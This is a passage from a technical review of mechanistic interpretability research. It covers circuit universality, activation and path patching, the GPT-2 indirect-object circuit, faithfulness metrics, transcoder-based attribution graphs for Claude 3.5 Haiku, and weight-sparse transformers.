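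The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

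### What remains of universality

These results count against a strong form of the universality claim, that different networks learn the same circuits. A modest change in architecture was enough to produce a different circuit for the same task. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that induction heads vary too, with some in GPT-2 relying on an earlier head that copies the position of the previous A so that the induction head can attend to the position after it.

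A weaker form of the claim has held up better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify an hour on a 12-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and 4. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and the frequencies together identify it.

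*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to other operations, such as combining permutations, with matrices in place of rotations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images.

Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because earlier studies had found that networks use every frequency for it rather than a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way those studies described the numbers. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 on a 7-hour clock. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. So multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which wrap around after 6. When the researchers analysed a network in terms of these exponents, they found a few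 clear frequencies and a clock. Earlier studies had missed this simple representation because they described the numbers poorly, as had also happened with the colours of the discs in Othello-GPT.

Circuits are therefore more or less universal depending on how abstractly researchers describe them. A circuit found in one network is a good hypothesis about another, but researchers still have to check it.

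### Why large models are harder

Much of the difficulty is the amount of work. By 2020, Olah's team had systematically studied thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and understood about 3,000 quite well. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to reverse-engineer one small network that performs a single task. Even a simple attention head becomes unwieldy when researchers write it out in terms of tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 gives an OV table of 2.5 billion entries.

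Circuits in large language models are hard to read from the weights partly because of the MLP layers. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many of their neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated features), so the weights between them have no clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their small models because they had had much less success understanding them, and Olsson and colleagues could not fully reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

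The residual stream gives researchers more connections to trace. In InceptionV1, they can mostly trace a unit back one layer at a time. In a transformer, any layer can use what any earlier layer added to the stream, so researchers have to consider every pair of layers, as well as longer paths through several layers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

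It is also harder to know what to look for in larger models. Researchers already knew the trigonometry of modular addition and could compare the network with exact formulas on every possible input, but nobody has such a formula for writing an essay. They therefore often start with a particular behaviour and change the model's activations to find out which components the behaviour depends on.

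## Circuits found by changing activations and measuring the effect

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Researchers can patch a component without first knowing what it does, so the method suits language models whose weights are too hard to interpret directly. A large effect shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but it doesn't show what the component computes.

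### Patching one component

To study how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", researchers pair this clean prompt with an altered one, "The Colosseum is in", which should end in "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
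3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but give one component, such as an attention head, its saved activation from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the scores have moved back towards their clean values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

If $D$ is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the component restores a share of

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

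Suppose $D$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −1 on the altered one and 2 after patching. Patching the component then restores 3 of the 4.5 points, or 67%. The shares for different components need not add up to 100%, because several components in a chain can each restore most of the difference.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching can't reveal which components recognise English or which establish that the answer should be a place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that pairing a prompt with its Italian translation would show where the model represents the language.

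Researchers generally prefer the difference between two scores to a probability. Adding 2 to a score might raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that merely damages the model can also improve the score difference. If a patch made "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, $D$ would rise from −1 to 0, and the component would seem to restore 22% of the difference even if it carried no information about Paris.

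Some researchers alter the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise made the MLP layers around layer 16 look especially important for recalling facts. The peak effect was two to five times as high as when Zhang and Nanda swapped the name of one landmark for another in the prompt. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and recommend swapping words instead.

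### Restoring and disrupting

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting altered values into the clean run. Patching clean values in tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching altered values in tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a behaviour that depends on two components, A and B:

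| The behaviour needs | One clean value in the altered run | One altered value in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Restores nothing, since the other is still altered | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B | Restores the behaviour | Breaks nothing, since the other still works |

A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore miss both components.

Restoring a late component also restores everything it computed from earlier ones. Suppose a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Giving the neuron its clean activation restores the prediction even though the head's output is still wrong. The head is part of the circuit, but this experiment alone would not reveal it.

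### Following one path

Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method, which works as follows for a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its value from the other prompt and hold all other heads at their original values.
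3. Save what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value.
5. Measure the change in the score difference.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the signal from passing through them, but it can still pass through MLP layers. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.

### A shortcut with gradients

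Each patch requires its own run of the model, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once. If a component's activation changes from $a_{\text{clean}}$ to $a_{\text{alt}}$, the estimated change in the score difference is

$$\Delta D \approx (a_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

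with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. For example, if a single activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is a fall of 1. The whole calculation takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and actual effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. A later version averages gradients at several points between the two activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that this makes the resulting circuits more faithful.

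### How GPT-2 small finds an indirect object

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time and scored it 3.56 higher on average. The researchers made the altered prompts by replacing the names in these sentences with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

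The task has a simple solution, which is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that seem to do this:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and signal that "John" is a repeat |
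| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it is |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", collect these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

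The researchers tested several of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they used each head's weights to calculate what it would output if it attended only to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for the repeated name itself and one for its position. By patching in activations from sentences with one or both signals changed, they found that the score difference was approximately

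$$D \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The induction heads mainly help to provide the position signal, whereas the induction heads in the previous section predicted the next word directly. Knowing a head's usual role is not enough to know what it does in a new circuit.

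To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. The researchers suggest that the backup heads may have formed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The negative name movers are also unexplained, though they may stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

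The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first made the model fail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from the three-name sentences. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name is repeated. If $F$ is the average score difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit, the three tests are:

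- **Faithfulness.** $F(C)$ should be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still match after losing the same set of heads $K$, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should always be small. If a model has two circuits that can each do the task, one of them alone is faithful, but removing it reveals the other.
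- **Minimality.** Each head should matter, at least once some other heads are gone. Every head passed, but some changed the score difference by only about 1% of its original value.

In the completeness test, the gap was small when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole group, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score difference. A simpler circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful as the full one, but failed the completeness test even with random sets. Measuring faithfulness alone therefore could not reveal that the simpler circuit lacked the backup and negative heads.

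If the explanation is right and the model detects the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. This is good evidence for the general idea, although someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

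### Automatic search

Finding this circuit took many separate experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with a method called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input:

1. Start with the full graph, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output and consider each edge leading into it.
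3. Give the edge its value from the altered prompt, and measure how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the increase is less than $\tau$.
5. Move to the next component back, and repeat until the search reaches the input.

The distance in step 3 is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

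Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which other researchers had already found by hand. But on the indirect-object task, it found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of performance measure and altered prompts.

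Edge attribution patching is faster because it ranks all the edges by their estimated effects and keeps the top ones. Syed and colleagues found that it was better than ACDC at recovering the hand-made circuits on two of three tasks, even though its estimates are inaccurate. They recommend using it first, then running ACDC on what remains. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains a program to choose which edges to remove. After training on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, the program also found a faithful circuit for a thirteenth.

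These methods identify the parts of a circuit, but people still have to work out what the parts do. AI agents may eventually take over some of this work. The indirect-object circuit is a poor test of whether they can, because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and refers to the published research.

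### Scores depend on how researchers remove the rest

The score of 87% depends on many choices that could reasonably have been different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Scores fell when they used activations from a single altered prompt instead of an average, or when they removed the other components at every token instead of following the token positions specified in the circuit. Scores rose substantially when they removed individual edges rather than whole heads.

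Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so removing edges at particular positions should be the fairest test. When average activations replaced those carried by the removed edges, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did. A score above 100% is also a mismatch with the full model, and an average can hide mismatches in both directions. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

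The percentage of the full model's score difference that a circuit reproduces also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has score differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

Miller and colleagues argue that the way activations are removed partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Setting activations to zero also deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit can pass the test only if it includes the components that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select between the names.

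Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero broke the program, while replacing it with its value from another input changed nothing. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, so search methods that used values from other inputs seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same method of removal to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be interpreted only if the method of removal is known.

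### Components that compensate

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which self-repair made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the score difference would lower that difference by only 0.6.

A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Removing several components together can reveal more, and so can path patching, which measures a head's direct effect before other heads can respond. Self-repair also makes it harder to decide which components belong in a circuit, because the backup heads do little on ordinary sentences but become important during the experiment.

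### Patching a direction can wake a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to find a feature's direction within a component. They can patch along a single direction $v$ of length one by changing only the projection onto it:

$$h' = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

where $h_A$ is the activation vector on the input that supplies the new value and $h_B$ is the one they change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the expected output even if the model does not normally use that direction.

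A layer with two neurons is enough to see how. Suppose that the first neuron tracks a property but later layers ignore it. The second neuron affects the output but is always 0 on these inputs. The activation vectors are $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$. Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now active, so the output changes as though the layer had passed on the property. Replacing the whole vector with $h_A$ would leave the output unchanged, as would patching either neuron separately. The patch used the first neuron's variation to activate a normally dormant pathway.

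MLP layers offer many opportunities for this, because they usually have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At least three quarters of their activation dimensions therefore have no effect on their output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a GPT-2 small MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names. The same method also found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that this one does encode the positions. The method can therefore work, but its results need checking.

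In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour, according to the summary in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a good defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model normally computes its answer, which requires evidence that the direction matters without the patch.

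### Many circuits can pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test inputs. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of about 45,500.

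Starting from an algorithm did not lead to a single explanation. The researchers took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons whose responses to interventions exactly matched each algorithm. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, with 159 different matches in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but using more than four tasks made no clear further difference.

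Some of this ambiguity arises because the tests are easy to pass. XOR has only four basic inputs and a yes-or-no answer, so a circuit can pass without matching the network's exact output. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in minor connections. The explanation of modular addition in the previous section met a stricter standard because it had to account for the network's scores as well as its answers. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that researchers shouldn't assume a faithful circuit is the only one, and preferring the smallest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity in their experiments.

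### A common benchmark

Search methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own tasks and scores, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 as a common standard. One part measures how faithful a method's circuits are over a range of circuit sizes. Attribution patching and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did well on this part.

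Another part tests whether a method can locate an intermediate quantity that the model uses in a task. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons. This part also judges a location by the effect of patching it, so a high score alone does not rule out a dormant pathway.

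## Circuits built from learned features, and networks trained to have simple circuits

The circuits found by patching consist mainly of whole attention heads or MLP layers, which play many unrelated roles in different texts. Researchers may find that a behaviour depends on an MLP layer with thousands of neurons and still not know which features in the layer matter or what it does with them. Some researchers therefore build circuits out of latents, which are much smaller parts that researchers can often name. Others train new networks whose own neurons and weights are simple enough to trace.

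### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are hard to build circuits from because each one describes the activation vector at a single point in the network. Suppose we have one autoencoder for the input of an MLP layer and another for its output. To learn how a "Texas" latent in the input affects an "Austin" latent in the output, we have to follow the signal through thousands of neurons. Each neuron's nonlinearity also makes its response to one feature depend on which other features are active.

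A transcoder imitates the whole layer instead. Like an autoencoder, it has an encoder $E$ that computes a few active latents and a decoder $D$ that adds up their directions. The difference is in what it reads and what it tries to produce:

$$\text{autoencoder: } D(E(y)) \approx y, \qquad \text{transcoder: } D(E(x)) \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

Each latent has an encoder vector $e$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct connection from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$. Researchers can interpret this number much as they interpret the weight between a wheel detector and a car detector.

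Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ contains the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

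Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged them into latents in the first layer.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and how they affected each other. Once they have trained the transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues build a graph as follows:

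1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Substitute the transcoder's reconstructions for the outputs of the MLP layers.
3. Add an error term to each reconstruction to make up the difference. If a true value is 5 and the reconstruction is 4.4, the error term is 0.6.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalization at their saved values.
5. Compute the effect of each active latent, token embedding and error term on every later latent and on the output.
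6. Prune the graph to the parts that affect the output most.
7. Group latents that play the same role, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

Step 4 makes everything between one latent and the next linear, so the effect of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. A latent with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, for example. The sum of these contributions determines whether $t$ becomes active, and how strongly.

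Pruning also has to take account of indirect effects. The researchers rescale the absolute effects on each latent so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $N$. The entries of $N^2$ then measure influence along paths of two steps, those of $N^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning the graph to its most influential latents typically makes it ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers simplify it further by hand.

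The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the latents' contributions inside the original model and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

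In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two pathways meet at latents that promote "Austin". The model seems to use a shortcut alongside these two steps.

The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" ones but barely affected the "capital" pathway, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the latents that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

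For the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, built a second graph, and found "California" latents where the "Texas" ones had been. When they then suppressed the "Texas" latents on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" step on this prompt. If it relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap probably would not have produced the capital of California. However, the researchers made artificially strong changes, suppressing latents by giving them negative values, which they never have in normal use. Some of the effects on other latents also follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so the changes in the model's answer are better evidence.

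### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to choose a rhyme before it writes the line, even though it produces one token at a time. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Making the change at any other token had no effect on the final word.

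In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a planned word, but not that it always does. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the transcoder missed some. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) later used transcoder circuits to study this kind of planning in other models.

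The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92, so the explanation is only approximate.

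The latent for "6 plus 9" is also active outside arithmetic, for example in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The year of publication is 1959 + 36, so it must end in 5. Replacing this latent with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which did not match the graph.

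### How well the substitute matches the model

Without error terms or fixed attention, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With the error terms and fixed attention, the substitute's output matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine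 similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

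Fixed attention is one reason for the failures. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model later has to complete "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why an attention head attended to it, which is the interesting part of what an induction head does. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, a graph can show that the model copied the letter B without showing how it determined that B was correct.

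Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added some of this missing information. An attention score compares the residual streams at two tokens, and each stream is approximately a sum of latent directions. Ignoring reconstruction errors and scaling, the score therefore splits into a contribution from every pair of latents:

$$\sum_{s,t} a_s a_t\, \big(d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_t\big)$$

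The number of pairs is a difficulty, since 200 active latents at each token give 40,000 pairs for a single head. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case no head has a simple explanation by itself.

Error terms leave a different gap, because the graph doesn't explain where they come from. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace why the model refused. A graph also leaves out inactive latents, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question, researchers may need to know why the latents for being unable to answer were inactive.

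### Missing steps and newer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can also match a model's output without matching the steps that produced it. Suppose the model computes B from A, and then C from B. Because a latent for A can write directly to later layers, the transcoder can learn to compute both B and C from A, without using B to compute C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of logical operations with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. Because this failure hides intermediate steps, it casts more doubt on apparent shortcuts in a graph than on intermediate steps the graph does show, such as "Texas".

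Newer designs improve the match in other ways. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active latents vary between layers while keeping the total at 360 per token. In a test on 100 prompts, the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms, rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The graphs therefore leave less unexplained, but the score does not measure whether the transcoder skips steps.

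Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether circuits need learned latents. They report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This avoids having to train a substitute for the neurons and the errors it would introduce. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of reconstruction and interpretability.

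Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building graphs of openly available language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a diffusion model, where each graph explains one latent at one position and time step, not a whole image. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed when further training turned a base model into a reasoning model.

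### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) combined latents with probes, geometric analysis and interventions to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters already on the line, compare the count with the width, and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens of different lengths, so its input doesn't include the character count.

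The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages followed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Ten latents divide this curve into overlapping pieces. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls within their ranges. They resemble the curve detectors in InceptionV1, each of which covers a range of orientations. The ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation, and neither requires a separate direction for every count.

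The curve makes it easier to detect the end of a line. A simplified version with a circle shows how. If count $i$ lies at angle $\theta i$ and line width $k$ at angle $\theta k$, an attention head can rotate one of them by $\theta\epsilon$ before comparing them. The dot product is then

$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

which is highest when $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of the line.

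The researchers found heads that do something similar with the real curves. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices brought the similarity close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. That head alone would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but other heads use different offsets, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can largely separate words that fit from words that don't.

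Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. On a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

The explanation also led to a new prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they also attend to the symbol "@@", after which the count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. These results come close to the fifth claim on the scale in the first section, an explained computation,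 though the researchers did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to solve the problem with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the latents. But the latents split one simple curve into many pieces with many connections, which they call a "complexity tax". Finding the curve took a lot of manual work, and it would be much harder for a concept that researchers cannot put on a numerical scale.

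### Training networks with few connections

Attribution graphs usually explain one prompt at a time. The dot products between encoder and decoder vectors in principle describe connections that hold for every prompt, but latents that are never active together can still have large dot products because millions of directions share the residual stream. These spurious connections, called interference weights, make it hard to see which connections matter.

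Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid the problem by training new models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons or take part in many unrelated computations.

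The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

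The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as a list gets longer, which suggests that a long nested list could fool the model. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one in 10 tokens. As predicted, the full model failed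 on long nested lists, and it also failed when an earlier comment contained extra opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

### The price of sparse weights

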